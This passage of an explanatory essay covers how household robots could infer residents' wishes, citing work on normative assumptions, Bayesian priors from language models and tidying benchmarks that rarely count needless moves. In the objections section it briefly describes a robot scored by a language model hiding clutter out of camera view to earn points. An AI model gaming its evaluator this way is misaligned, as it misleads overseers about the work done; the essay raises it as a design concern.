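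Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes p and R, and show that some absurd explanations are among the simplest in any reasonable programming language. In one, she wants nothing and her planner outputs π. In another, everything she does is what she wanted at that moment. In a third, she wants the opposite of everything she does and always picks the worst action by her own standards.

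The same reversal works on a sensible explanation. If p and R describe Alice well, then −p and −R produce identical behaviour, and the program is hardly any longer because it only flips two signs. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a woman who loves her vase and looks after it from one who hates it and always fails to get rid of it. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any believable account of a person must be long because it has to specify all her biases, but they present this as a conjecture.

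In terms of probability, the missing piece is P(p):

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The left side is the probability of her behaviour if R is what she wants. To calculate it, the robot has to weight every planner she might have by its plausibility, P(p). Observation can't provide those weights, so they have to come from assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is. RLSP makes one such assumption when it treats Alice as approximately rational. Without that assumption, her intact vase would be equally good evidence that she had been trying to break it.

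People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they must share some normative assumptions. In *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, Armstrong proposes that a robot could get these assumptions from a language model. He starts from an objection by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said it would be ridiculous to suppose that Garry Kasparov was trying to lose, and failed, when he won a chess game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong agrees about Kasparov but says he has tried to lose to his young daughter, and sometimes failed. A weak move against Deep Blue would be a mistake, while the same move against the daughter might be deliberate, and a program needs to know about prizes and children to tell the difference.

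Armstrong tested this on GPT-3, an early language model. He described Kasparov playing Deep Blue for $700,000 and making a poor queen move, and the model answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win. When the opponent was Kasparov's young daughter, whom he was encouraging to play, it answered that he probably cared more about her enjoyment than about winning. Two prompts illustrate the idea but don't test it much, though current models would handle both easily.

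General knowledge therefore affects both parts of a household robot's inference. It provides the prior, which is how common a wish is, and it indicates what someone with that wish would be likely to do, which determines the likelihood ratio. A robot that didn't know what a laid table was for would not realise that the table had anything to do with the jigsaw.

### Objections to Armstrong's proposal

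Armstrong cautions that a language model works with descriptions, so its words have to refer to the right things in the world. One commenter on the post replied that this should not be much of a problem because text reflects the world. People write "dogs are mammals" more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. Another reply argued that a system with a goal stated in words will be under pressure to stretch the meanings of those words. The commenter thought this could happen only if that system also controlled the one interpreting the goal, but a further reply pointed out that the first system could still mislead the second. For example, a robot that earns points whenever a language model classifies the room as tidy might push the clutter to where the camera can't see it. This seems a good reason not to train a robot simply to score well with the model, but it matters less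 if the robot only consults the model before deciding whether to move something.

Another commenter doubted that text contains much reliable information about goals, because people rarely write that someone did one thing and therefore wanted another, and goals are hard to put into words. Behaviour is easier to describe, so the commenter suggested asking what a person with each goal would do and then seeing which goal fits. Armstrong replied that the model already goes straight from behaviour to goals, and that he had in mind a series of questions, including how to check its guess and what else it would need to know. The commenter's version is closer to state-based inference, and amounts to asking the model how likely a family who wanted to keep a jigsaw would be to lay the table around it. The commenter also thought that more varied behaviour could settle cases where several goals fit, but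 Armstrong and Mindermann proved that more behaviour isn't enough without assumptions about the planner.

A third objection is that developers' decisions affect which normative assumptions a robot gets. A commenter tried the chess prompts on two versions of GPT-3. The one trained with human feedback gave the same sensible answers, while the original gave a huge range of creative but unhelpful ones. The original may still have had the knowledge, since a model trained only to continue text may continue a question in many ways. But the commenter pointed out that the developers had chosen whose feedback to use and what to ask for, and could have chosen differently. People's assumptions also vary, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

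Another suggestion was that facts about human evolution could replace normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a similar idea. They thought it would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it was wrong to assume people want what evolution favours. Facts about evolution would also be of little use in deciding whether a robot should leave a jigsaw undisturbed.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should follow the standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of trying to match an individual's preferences. A good cleaner leaves a half-finished jigsaw alone without having to work out what its owner wants. Text would be more useful under this approach, because people write a lot about how cleaners and guests should behave. But Tan and colleagues want the people affected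 to negotiate these standards, so a language model could at most provide a first draft.

### Why a formula still needs human values

A designer who uses a general formula, such as an impact penalty, still has to build in some knowledge of what people care about to decide which changes count, because every action changes an enormous number of things. A robot that crosses a room warms the air and moves dust, and by a purely physical measure these changes could easily outweigh a broken vase. Small changes also have unpredictable consequences, since a resident who leaves the house a minute later may meet different people.

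Limiting what the robot can perceive would help a little. A robot that can't detect air molecules won't try to avoid moving them, but it might also miss a gas leak. A formula without human values can't capture which changes are harmful, because that depends on too many details of human life.

Impact penalties could still be useful despite this argument. A penalty may need only a broad sample of what people care about, which is much less than a full account of their values, and a language model seems well suited to listing items for that sample, such as vases, papers and dry floors. The list would determine which changes the penalty formula measures. This combination would still have trouble with irreversible changes that the resident welcomes, such as using up the last battery.

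### A jigsaw in three homes

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how to combine the prior, the evidence and the seriousness of mistakes. A robot has to clear a dining table with a half-finished jigsaw on it. Using only general knowledge, a language model gives a probability of 0.7 that the residents of such a home want the jigsaw to stay.

The easiest way to combine this with evidence is to use odds, meaning the probability that the jigsaw should stay divided by the probability that it should go. Here the prior odds are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. The robot multiplies them by the likelihood ratio:

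posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In home A, someone has sorted the loose pieces by colour and kept plates and cups well away from them. This is six times more probable if the residents want to keep the jigsaw, so the odds rise to 14 and the probability rises from 0.7 to 0.93. In home B, some of the pieces are back in the box and someone has laid the table for a meal. This is eight times more probable if they want the jigsaw cleared, so the ratio is 1/8 and the probability falls to 0.23. Home C provides no evidence either way, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.7.

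Whether to clear the jigsaw also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that it should stay, C the cost of wrongly clearing it and L the cost of wrongly leaving it. Clearing has an expected cost of p × C, and leaving has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. The robot should clear the jigsaw only if the first is smaller, which means:

p < L / (L + C)

If wrongly clearing an object is twice as bad as wrongly leaving it, the threshold is 1/3. If it is 20 times as bad, perhaps because the family has spent weeks on the jigsaw, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05.

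| Home | Likelihood ratio | Probability it should stay | Wrongly clearing costs 2 times as much | Wrongly clearing costs 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: signs of care | 6 | 0.93 | Leave | Leave |
| B: partly boxed, table laid | 1/8 | 0.23 | Clear | Leave |
| C: no evidence | 1 | 0.70 | Leave | Leave |

In home C, as with the far-away vase, the robot's decision depends entirely on the prior. If the model had given a prior of 0.2 instead of 0.7, the robot would have cleared the jigsaw at the lower cost, and nothing in the room would have corrected the error. An error in the text prior is therefore most dangerous in homes that provide the least evidence, and a robot may encounter many of these on its first day.

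How much evidence the robot needs before it clears the jigsaw depends on how bad wrongly clearing it would be compared with wrongly leaving it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, evidence about 2.3 times more probable under "clear it" than under "keep it" is enough to change the decision. If wrongly clearing is twice as bad, the evidence must be about 4.7 times more probable, and if it is 20 times as bad, about 47 times. Evidence from the home matters most when the prior is close to the threshold, which for a middling prior like this one happens when the two mistakes are about equally bad. When wrongly clearing would be much worse, general knowledge that people value their jigsaws may be enough for the robot to leave all three alone.

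That caution means the robot leaves the jigsaw out in home B, even though there is a 77% chance that the family wants the table clear for dinner. Asking would help most in this case. If the answer is reliable, asking removes an expected loss of 0.77 × L in home B when the stakes are high, compared with only 0.07 × L in home A.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The calculation works only if 0.7 is a prior. If the model has seen a photograph of the table, its answer is already a posterior. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed language models the results of biased coin flips in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They found that the models updated broadly as probability theory requires, and that the models' errors came mainly from poor priors. A living room is much more complicated than a coin, but this is some reason to think a model's answer about a photograph already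 combines the prior with the evidence.

Suppose a designer overlooks this in home B. The model gives a probability of 0.23 based on the photograph. The designer's program then detects the laid table and the boxed pieces and multiplies the odds by 1/8 again. The probability drops to about 0.035. This is below 1/21, the threshold when wrongly clearing a jigsaw is 20 times as bad as wrongly leaving it, so the robot clears a jigsaw that it should have left.

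To avoid this, the designer can use the model's answer to the photograph unchanged, or get a true prior first and add the evidence separately. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) describes a way to get a prior by repeatedly feeding a model's inferences back to it. GPT-4's priors broadly resembled people's in tasks such as predicting everyday quantities. Asking about the jigsaw with and without the photograph would also show how much weight the model gave to the room. If its odds were 2.33 without the photograph and 14 with it, the implied likelihood ratio of the evidence would be 6.

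Evidence can also overlap within a single room. The laid table and the boxed pieces in home B may both result from one decision to eat there, so a single ratio of 1/8 must cover both. A program that applied 1/8 to each clue separately would get 1/64 and wrongly clear the jigsaw, as before. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) studies this problem in language models that combine several reports from one source, and warns that instructing a model to allow for the overlap can also make it discount the evidence too much.

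## Tests in simulated homes: where objects belong

Researchers can test general knowledge on its own by simulating a home where nobody lives. A simulated robot enters the untidy home with no instructions and has to explore, work out which objects are out of place and put them somewhere better. Moving an object that is already where it should be is a side effect. Each study could therefore count both the misplaced objects that the robot failed to tidy and the objects that it moved but should have left alone. Most studies report the first count in detail and the second hardly at all.

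### How Housekeep defines a tidy home

Housekeep, the test by Kant and colleagues, defines tidiness using the judgments of 372 people recruited online. They sorted each room's receptacles and ranked those where an object would be before tidying and those where it would be afterwards. Ten people answered for every pairing of 268 kinds of object with 17 types of room, which took over 1,600 hours in all.

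People were told to assume that every object was clean and unopened, so a plate was unlikely to belong in the sink. This made the answers easier to compare, but it left out differences in objects' condition, which determine what to do with the cup in Kwon and colleagues' test.

Even so, people only partly agreed on where objects belong. Kant and colleagues dropped the two answers in every ten that agreed least with the rest, but on a standard measure, about 90% of the remaining data still showed only "fair" to "moderate" agreement. Agreement was higher for tools and stationery, which have obvious places, than for fruit, medicines and packaged food.

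A program makes a messy home by putting seven to ten objects into one of 14 simulated homes. It puts three to five of them on receptacles where more than half of the people called them misplaced, and the rest where more than half called them correctly placed. No object starts in a position where neither answer had a majority, so the robot is never tested on an object that 40% of people would put away and 40% would leave.

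### How the robot decides what is misplaced

The robot scores every pairing of an object with a receptacle and a room. It multiplies two estimates:

P(receptacle, room | object) = P(room | object) × P(receptacle | object, room)

The score for pairing an object with a receptacle is the likelihood that the object belongs in the room multiplied by the likelihood that it belongs on that receptacle, given the room. If a salt-shaker scored 0.6 for the kitchen and 0.5 for the counter within the kitchen, the pairing would score 0.3. The room matters because a plate can go on a kitchen counter but not on a bathroom counter.

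Kant and colleagues tried two ways of getting these estimates from RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. In the first, RoBERTa completed a sentence about where people usually put the object in that room. This comes closest to using only what the model learned from text. In the second, RoBERTa only turned words into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and a small network then learned from the human judgements to match objects with places. Of the 19 broad classes of object, the network learned from 8, including forks and gloves, and its final test used 9 others, including bananas and scissors.

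The scores measure how near the top of the robot's ranking the correct places came, with 1 meaning that every correct place ranked above every incorrect one. For receptacles and unfamiliar objects, the trained network scored 0.81, sentence completion 0.42 and a random order 0.46. For rooms, the scores were 0.65, 0.52 and 0.59. The language model did no better than chance without human examples to learn from. GloVe, an older and simpler way of turning words into numbers, scored similarly to the trained network when given the same training, at 0.76 for receptacles and 0.66 for rooms. Most of the robot's knowledge of tidiness seems to have come from people's answers about other objects, with text helping to extend those answers to new ones. These results are a poor guide to what current models know, because the language model was small and was asked only to fill in one missing word.

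The robot treats an object as misplaced if its current receptacle scores below a cut-off. Kant and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 score on a set of practice homes. F1 combines the share of the robot's picks that were right with the share of the right answers that it found. Unlike the threshold for clearing the jigsaw, this cut-off doesn't account for how bad each mistake would be.

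The robot explores for 16 steps, updates its scores, and begins tidying as soon as it has found an object to move and a better place for it. Exploring for 512 steps at a time revealed more misplaced objects but left too little time to put them away.

### Success rates

The main measure, *object success*, is the share of objects that ended in a correct place, out of all those that were misplaced at the start or that the robot picked up at any point. To find out which part of the system was failing, Kant and colleagues also ran it with perfect substitutes, using the human answers instead of the language model and a complete map instead of exploration.

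| Source of judgements | Knowledge of the home | Object success, familiar kinds | Object success, unfamiliar kinds | Homes left fully tidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | Complete map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Human answers | Exploration | 0.64 | 0.65 | 35% |
| Language model | Complete map | 0.44 | 0.32 | 2–4% |
| Language model | Exploration | 0.30 | 0.23 | 1% |

The simulator told the robot the name of everything it saw and let it pick things up by pointing at them. When the robot also had a complete map, nearly all the remaining loss came from poor judgement about where things belong. Mistakes also compound when there are several objects to move. If the robot has to move four objects and has a 44% chance of getting each one right, it gets all four right about 4% of the time (0.44⁴), which matches the result for familiar kinds of object.

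### Counting the objects it should have left alone

The robot sometimes moved things that were already in the right place. Kant and colleagues plotted its progress in a sample of test runs. In some runs in the larger of two homes, it rearranged several objects without having come across a single misplaced one. In about a quarter of the runs in the same home, it saw the misplaced objects but never moved anything.

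They give no separate rate for needless moves, and such moves can even raise object success. Suppose four objects are misplaced and the robot deals with one, for a score of 1/4. If it also moves two objects that were fine where they were, for example a salt-shaker from the kitchen counter to a cabinet, and most people would accept both new places, its score doubles to 3/6.

Another of their measures, pick-and-place efficiency, does penalize moving objects that were already in place. For each object the robot handled, it divides the number of pick-ups and put-downs needed by the number made, and gives zero if the object ended up in the wrong place. An object already in place needed none, so it scores zero. The full system averaged 0.41 with familiar kinds of object and 0.35 with unfamiliar ones. So at most 59% of the familiar objects it handled, and 65% of the unfamiliar ones, were in place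 to begin with. The true shares are probably much lower, because a misplaced object that the robot moved to another wrong place also scores zero. But these figures don't rule out that the robot disturbed as many objects as it tidied.

### Learning what looks out of place

The robot in *TIDEE* learned where objects belong from simulated rooms instead of from people's answers. The designers of AI2-THOR, a home simulator, had already put objects in sensible places, and the study treats those places as correct. A program makes each mess by picking five objects in a room and either dropping each one at a random spot or throwing it. The simulator's physics determines where the objects land. The robot trained on 8,000 of these messes.

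The system uses two kinds of clue to judge whether an object is out of place. One network takes the camera image as input. Another program works out which objects are near or on top of each other and describes this in sentences, such as "The alarm clock is on the sofa". The language model BERT then classifies each sentence as describing an object in or out of place. A combined version uses both the image and the sentences.

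The study scored each version out of 100 on finding objects in images and classifying them correctly. The combined version got 58.4 for objects in place and 43.8 for objects out of place, about a point more than the image alone, which got 57.6 and 42.4. The sentences alone got 41.1 and 22.3, but they reached 96.2 and 85.2 on a stricter version of the test when the simulator supplied the true names and positions of everything. The robot's main difficulty was seeing the room accurately, since deciding what was out of place was fairly easy once it knew what was resting on what.

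The program scattered objects at random, which probably made misplaced ones easier to spot. A pillow behind the toilet doesn't look like anyone's choice, and the study concedes that real messes may differ. A laptop that someone leaves on the bed because she works there would be harder to judge.

To choose a new place, the robot compares the object and the current room with a stored network of objects and their positions in 20 example rooms. This lets it use details that the object's name leaves out. Tall lamps often stand on the floor, for example, while short ones usually stand beside a bed. Five people then chose between pairs of placements shown in pictures:

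- They preferred the robot's placement to the spot where the object had lain in the mess 92% of the time.
- They preferred it to a receptacle that the robot had found by exploring at random 65% of the time.
- They preferred it to the most common receptacle for that kind of object 54% of the time.
- They preferred it to the designers' original placement 34% of the time, where 50% would mean that the two were equally good.

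The third result suggests that a simple table of where each kind of object usually goes would do most of the work.

The study doesn't count how many objects the robot moved that were already in place. The 92% figure is weak evidence that most of the objects it picked up needed moving, since people would presumably have preferred the original position of anything already in place.

A second experiment in the same study comes closer to measuring the side effect, though it tests memory instead of general knowledge. The robot sees a room as it should be, then has to restore it after someone has moved things. One score is the share of displaced objects that the robot put back, but it drops to zero if the robot moved even one object that was in place. A simplified version of the TIDEE robot scored 11.6%, against 0.5% for the best earlier method. Another measure divides the number of misplaced objects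 at the end by the number at the start. The earlier method scored 110%, so on average it left more objects misplaced than it found. The TIDEE robot scored 94%, or 101% when its sense of its own movements was slightly inaccurate, so it left about as many objects misplaced as it found, even though it had seen the correct arrangement.

The researchers could also change which placements the robot treated as normal. They trained it further with the rule that an alarm clock does not belong on a desk, and its confidence that the clock was out of place rose from about 0.1 to between 0.62 and 0.76 in three test rooms. This took 9,000 extra rounds of training, whereas TidyBot, a year later, needed only a few typed examples.

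### Asking a language model to set a table

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Task and Motion Planning with Large Language Models for Object Rearrangement*, got much more out of a language model without training it on anyone's judgements. Their system, LLM-GROP, has a robot fetch tableware from other tables and set a dining table with it. It works in five steps:

1. It asks GPT-3 for a typical way to position the objects, which gives answers such as putting the fork to the left of the plate.
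2. A logic program checks the answer for contradictions. One answer put the fruit bowl below the dinner fork and later to the right of it. When this happens, the system asks again.
3. It asks GPT-3 how many centimetres apart the objects should be. For a dinner knife and plate, the answer was about 5 to 7.
4. It tries out positions close to the suggested ones and rejects any that overlap, hang over the edge of the table or break the relations from step 1.
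5. A planner decides which layout to use, and where the robot should stand, by weighing the chance of success against the effort.

The last two steps are necessary because GPT-3 has no information about the size of this table or these plates, or about the chair in the way.

Five students rated pictures of the results from 1 to 5, where 5 means the table meets an experienced waiter's standard. LLM-GROP beat three simpler systems on all eight table settings. A later version of the study, *LLM-GROP* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), reports average ratings between 3.79 and 4.33 for GPT-3 and compares it with newer models. GPT-4 got 4.98 for a plate, fork and knife, but only 2.22 for a setting with five objects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 1.00 for the same five objects, which under the guidelines means that essential items are missing. On a real robot, the system completed 38 of 45 trials, with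 average ratings between 3.06 and 3.93.

Neither version measures needless moves, and the task leaves little room for them, because the user has asked for a set table, the objects start elsewhere, and the robot has to move every object on its list. Table setting also suits a language model unusually well because people have written down its conventions so often, while no published guide covers which papers on a particular desk are still in use. Zhang and colleagues warn that a robot that relies on common sense instead of asking may infer preferences that the user doesn't have.

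### Why grouping is not enough

A robot can know which objects go together and still leave a table looking untidy. *Tidy Up the Table* (Xu and Hsu, 2023) began with a survey in which over 90% of people ranked grouping similar objects first and a neat appearance second. The two can conflict. For example, a pencil belongs with a notebook because people use them together, but it lines up better with a fork.

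They compared three ways of tidying 70 simulated tables, and 30 people judged whether the objects in each result were sensibly grouped and neatly laid out. When GPT-4 chose the exact position of every object, no more than 32% of the judgements were favourable on either count. When GPT-4 only chose which objects to put near each other, and a program found free space for them, 78.2% of the judgements were favourable for grouping and 30.1% for layout. The full method kept GPT-4's groups but used a second network to pick the neatest of the available positions, and scored over 90% on both. Its grouping score was higher, even though the groups were the same, because people find it hard to see groups in a crooked layout.

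To train the second network to measure neatness, Xu and Hsu started with tidy tables and had a program move one object at random at a time, so that each picture was probably messier than the one before. They then trained the network to tell earlier pictures from later ones. This saved them from collecting thousands of human ratings, but the network therefore treats every irregular arrangement as accidental. It would presumably rate a half-finished jigsaw, or receipts spread out for a tax return, as untidy.

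Xu and Hsu don't report how many objects the robot moved unnecessarily. Every table starts in a random arrangement, so nobody wanted any of the objects to stay where they were.

### Later models and newer tests

Far stronger models have since replaced all of these. *DSADF* (2025) tested several systems in Housekeep's simulated homes and found that GPT-4o put 85.25% of objects in the right place in one task, while a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model managed 88.58% in another. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 0.23 from 2022, because that test used unfamiliar objects, whereas here the system knew the objects and room layouts and only the combinations of misplaced objects were new. A perfect score means the system found and correctly placed every misplaced object, so the scores don't show how often it moved anything else.

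*Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning* (2026) reuses Housekeep's human answers to decide where objects go in its own simulated homes, so that its researchers' choices don't favour their method.

Other recent work allows more than one right answer. *LLM-Empowered Embodied Agent for Memory-Augmented Task Planning in Household Robotics* (2025) scores each placement first strictly, against an intended plan, and then leniently, accepting reasonable alternatives. In one task, organising a desk, the objects that a VLM extracted from the scene included crumbs and a bag of chips, but also a potted plant, a cord and a white wall. A robot given this list has to work out which items it should not tidy.

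The closest successor in design is a test in *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), where a robot has to find household jobs for itself in 50 simulated layouts. In the room-tidying scenario, an agent running GPT-6 Astra earned 17.4% of the available progress score, compared with 9.5% for one running Claude Opus 5.5 and 6.0% for one running Gemini 4 Argon. The GPT-6 Astra agent achieved the best result, 20.7%, after ten rounds of improving its own tools.

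These low scores mostly reflect trouble carrying out movements. Mao and colleagues found that the agents often planned sensible jobs but got stuck repeating a movement that had failed. In an easier test, the robot only had to touch the objects that needed attention, within a limited number of touches. The same three agents found 35.2%, 24.5% and 36.5% of them, while VLAs working alone found less than 2%. The limit discourages a robot from touching everything. In longer tasks, a robot can also lose credit if it disturbs something it has already put away. But the main results don't show how often the robots disturbed objects they should have left alone. The robots also receive information about the user, so the test doesn't isolate general knowledge as Housekeep does.

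### Limits of a home without a resident

Robots look safer in these tests than they would be in a real home, because the tests have a higher proportion of misplaced objects. In Housekeep, about half of the objects are misplaced, but in most real homes the great majority are probably where somebody wants them. Suppose a robot correctly identifies 80% of misplaced objects and wrongly picks out 10% of the others. In a test home with four misplaced objects and five in place, it will move about 3.2 misplaced objects and 0.5 that were in place, so 14% of its moves are side effects. In a real home with four misplaced objects and 200 in place, the same robot will move about 3.2 misplaced objects and 20 that were in place, so 86% of its moves are side effects. A success rate from a simulated home is therefore a poor guide to how much a robot would disturb in a real one, unless the study also reports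 how often the robot moves objects that were in place.

The correct answers are also averages. Kant and colleagues calculated what share of people would agree with each final placement. Even the robot that used the human answers and had a complete map scored 0.65, which means that on average about a third of people would not have called its placements correct. This robot made no mistakes by the standards of the test, but in a particular home it would still sometimes put things where the owner doesn't want them.

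Looking more carefully would not have helped the robot, because no resident had arranged the objects. In Housekeep, a program placed every object using the averaged answers. In the TIDEE study, the simulator's designers chose the tidy positions and random forces made the mess. Nobody had lived with the results, so the arrangements provided no evidence of personal preferences (a likelihood ratio of 1). This makes simulated homes a good way to measure general knowledge by itself, but they can't show whether a robot would notice that a resident keeps her medicines beside the kettle on purpose or would put them away in the bathroom.

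## Human judgements about real surfaces and arrangements

Photographs of real homes have an advantage over simulated ones because they show objects where someone actually left them. Kwon and colleagues collected such photographs to test whether a language model could decide what a robot should do with each object without asking the owner. They see common sense as a prior that can guide a robot when nobody has expressed a preference and reduce how much people have to explain when they do.

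Most people would leave alone the Lego sports car in the study's opening example, but they might take apart a toddler's car made of chunky blocks and put the pieces away. Both are toy cars on a desk, so the robot has to identify which one is there before it can choose correctly. If a bag hid part of the car, no model could identify it from the first photograph, and the robot would have to look from another angle.

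### Finding out about each object

The system works in rounds:

1. It starts with a list of the objects on the surface. In the experiments, the researchers supplied the correct names, so the system never mistook one object for another.
2. GPT-4 considers how to tidy each object appropriately and asks a yes-or-no question about it. For example, it might reason that a model someone has built should stay on display but a toy should go away, and so ask whether the car is made of Lego.
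3. GPT-4 chooses the best angle for a close-up: front, back, left, right or top. For an opaque mug it chooses the top, because a photograph from the side wouldn't show what is inside.
4. A VLM called InstructBLIP looks at the close-up and answers yes, no or unknown.
5. The system adds the answers to what it already knows and goes back to step 2. After up to five rounds, GPT-4 picks one of five actions for each object.

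The five options for the sports car were to leave it as it is, put a fallen model back on its stand, arrange a remote-controlled car neatly with its controller and cable, leave a collectible car in its packaging, or reattach loose parts. GPT-4 correctly left the car as it was. But Kwon and colleagues didn't include an option to take the car apart, which is the mistake the example is about, so GPT-4 couldn't have made it.

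GPT-4 is allowed to ask only questions that a photograph can answer, and its instructions include the line "DO NOT ask whether the object is currently being used." This makes sense in a test based on photographs, but whether a robot should leave an object alone often depends on whether someone is still using it, as with a book left open on the arm of a chair. The system can ask only about visible signs of use, such as whether a charging cable is connected to a device.

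### The MessySurfaces test

For their dataset, MessySurfaces, Kwon and colleagues asked 51 people to photograph cluttered surfaces. Each person picked four to six objects on a surface, then took one wide photograph of the surface and five close-ups of each object. The 70 surfaces include 45 office desks, 8 kitchen counters, 5 bedroom tables, and 4 each of bathroom counters, living room tables and dining tables, so the results mostly concern desks.

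A language model wrote the answer options by listing five conditions that each object might be in and a suitable action for each condition, including leaving the object alone. Five annotators looked at all the photographs and chose the option that fitted best, and the most popular choice became the correct answer. The researchers dropped 16 objects for which most annotators thought no option fitted, which left 308.

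The paper describes 68% of objects as occluded in the wide photographs. The figure is how often annotators said that the wide photograph couldn't answer a question about an object, so it probably includes objects that were in plain view but too small to make out.

The researchers compared the full system with three simpler versions, first on the photographs and then with a real robot arm. The table shows how much more accurate the full system was. Each figure averages two sets of results, one with InstructBLIP answering the questions and one with a person answering them.

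| Simpler version | Lead on 308 photographed objects | Lead on 11 objects with a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Asks no questions, knows only the objects' names | 27.7 points | 13.5 points |
| Asks factual questions, such as what colour the cup is | 5 points (not significant) | 13.5 points |
| Asks questions but takes no close-ups | 6 points (not significant) | 18 points |

Kwon and colleagues report an average improvement of 12.9% on photographs. This is the mean of 27.7%, 5% and 6%, and most of it comes from the 27.7% improvement over asking nothing.

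That comparison is also the most useful one here, because the 27.7-point gap shows how much the model gained from facts about the particular objects. The version without questions had little to go on except its text prior, since its input established only that there was, say, a cup on the desk. GPT-4 may be able to predict that people wash a cup with dried residue in it and leave a clean one alone, but it can't apply this to a particular cup without information about whether there is residue. Annotators rated the model's pairings of conditions and actions 4.1 out of 5 for appropriateness, which suggests that it could choose a suitable action once it had the object's condition.

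The size of the gap partly reflects how the researchers built the test. They told the language model to make the five conditions significantly different from each other, so a system that doesn't know the condition has to guess. In a real home, the condition of many objects may not affect what a robot should do with them.

The evidence that the system has to ask the right questions is weaker. People rated its questions as much more useful for tidying than the factual ones, but the system's lead over the factual version was small enough to be due to chance. Its choice of angle didn't matter much either. The better version of InstructBLIP answered 52.0% of questions correctly from the wide photograph, 56.3% from the angle that GPT-4 chose and 56.7% from the front. Guessing among three answers would score about 33%, so the VLM was a weak part of the system, and a current one would presumably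 do much better. The questions also became less useful in later rounds. Kwon and colleagues suggest that few questions remain about something like a keyboard that can be answered without touching it or talking to the people in the room.

The reported accuracy measures how often the system chose the correct option, but not how often it would have disturbed something that people would leave alone. Wiping a clean keyboard therefore counts as the same size of error as ruining a model somebody built.

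The researchers set up two surfaces for the trial with the robot arm. One was a child's play area with a block structure, a half-built train set and a Lego sports car. The other held things to throw away, recycle or keep, including a half-eaten banana and an unopened can of yerba mate. When a person answered the questions, the system did as well as a human who could see everything. But each of the 11 objects is worth about nine points, so leads of 13.5 and 18 points amount to one or two objects. The researchers also chose objects whose right action would be obvious, so the trial avoided cases where people disagree.

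### When annotators disagree

On the photographs, even a person who saw every close-up often disagreed with the majority answer. Kwon and colleagues suspected this was because some objects have no single most appropriate treatment. Their annotators, who all lived in the US or the UK, agreed with each other 67% of the time on average.

If this means that 67% of annotators typically chose the most popular answer, a robot that always gave that answer would still choose differently from about one person in three on each object. On a desk with five objects, only about 14% of people would agree with all five of its choices (0.67⁵), assuming disagreement about one object doesn't predict disagreement about another. But some of the disagreement must come from the photographs. Annotators might see different amounts of dirt in a cup, while its owner would know whether it was clean.

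Kwon and colleagues also tried adding preferences. They picked nine questions on which the person and the system had given the same wrong answer, and asked one participant whether a missing preference could explain each mistake. The participant thought it could in eight cases and suggested a preference for each. The researchers used one of the eight to adjust their instructions to GPT-4, then tested it on the other seven. Accuracy improved by 86%, or six of the seven.

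The sample is tiny and includes no owners' preferences. The participant was explaining why strangers had disagreed, and the explanations fit the majority answers suspiciously well. The missing preference was that some dust is acceptable on a controller, but no sign of dirt is acceptable on a keyboard. The experiment shows that GPT-4 can apply a stated preference, but it is weak evidence that unstated preferences caused the disagreements.

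The seven questions show that common sense can lead to doing too much or too little. In three, the person and the system would have washed a cup, cleaned a controller or trimmed a candle wick when most annotators would not. In another three, they would have left a keyboard or mouse that most annotators wanted cleaned.

### From a majority to one household

A majority of five people is also an unreliable guide to what most people want. Suppose 60% of people would leave a certain cup alone and 40% would wash it. A majority of five randomly chosen people will favour washing it about 32% of the time. Collecting more answers, as Kant and colleagues did, makes this less likely. But even with many answers, the result is only the probability that a randomly chosen person would want the cup left alone. That probability is a good prior for a household the robot knows nothing about, but a poor test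 of whether the robot has understood a particular household.

To test that, researchers need to know what the residents do. For *Break Out the Silverware*, Levi Richter, Mirsky and Glickman (2025) collected 100 examples from 74 people's kitchens. Each participant photographed the kitchen and marked where they kept things such as the bottle opener, the plastic food containers, the painkillers or the screwdrivers. Other people then guessed from the photograph which drawer or cupboard held each item.

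The people who guessed were right about 30% of the time. The photographs showed about 19 containers on average, so random guessing would have scored around 5%. General knowledge therefore made a correct guess about six times more likely. The guessers' agreement with one another was only 0.37 on a scale from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (complete agreement), although Levi Richter and colleagues had started from the idea that people have "deeply shared expectations about household organization".

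The test gives no credit to somebody who picks the drawer next to the right one, and painkillers and screwdrivers have no obvious place in a kitchen. In a larger set of 6,500 examples based on public photographs, agreement was higher for bottle openers (0.49) and plates (0.48) than for food containers (0.27).

The best computer system in the study described each drawer and cupboard in words, such as "close to the sink", and asked a language model to choose. It came close to the human score. A stronger model might use clues that people miss, but if two kitchens look alike and their owners keep the painkillers in different drawers, it can't get both right from general knowledge alone.

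A robot could rely on general knowledge only for the objects that people treat alike. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, asked 200 people in which room they kept each of 15 objects and how fixed its place was, from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). Toothbrushes, dish soap, pillows and blankets scored at least 4.3. Chargers were among the least fixed. The researchers' system combines a general prediction of the room with one based on the resident's answers to a short personality questionnaire:

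P(room) = α × P_personal(room) + (1 − α) × P_general(room)

α = (4.3 − ρ) / (4.3 − 3.8), limited to the range from 0 to 1

ρ is people's rating of how fixed the object's place is. When ρ is 4.3 or above, α is 0 and the system uses only the general prediction. When ρ is 3.8 or below, it uses only the personal one, and at 4.05 it gives them equal weight. When people compared the two predictions without knowing which was which, they preferred the personal one mainly for objects without a fixed place.

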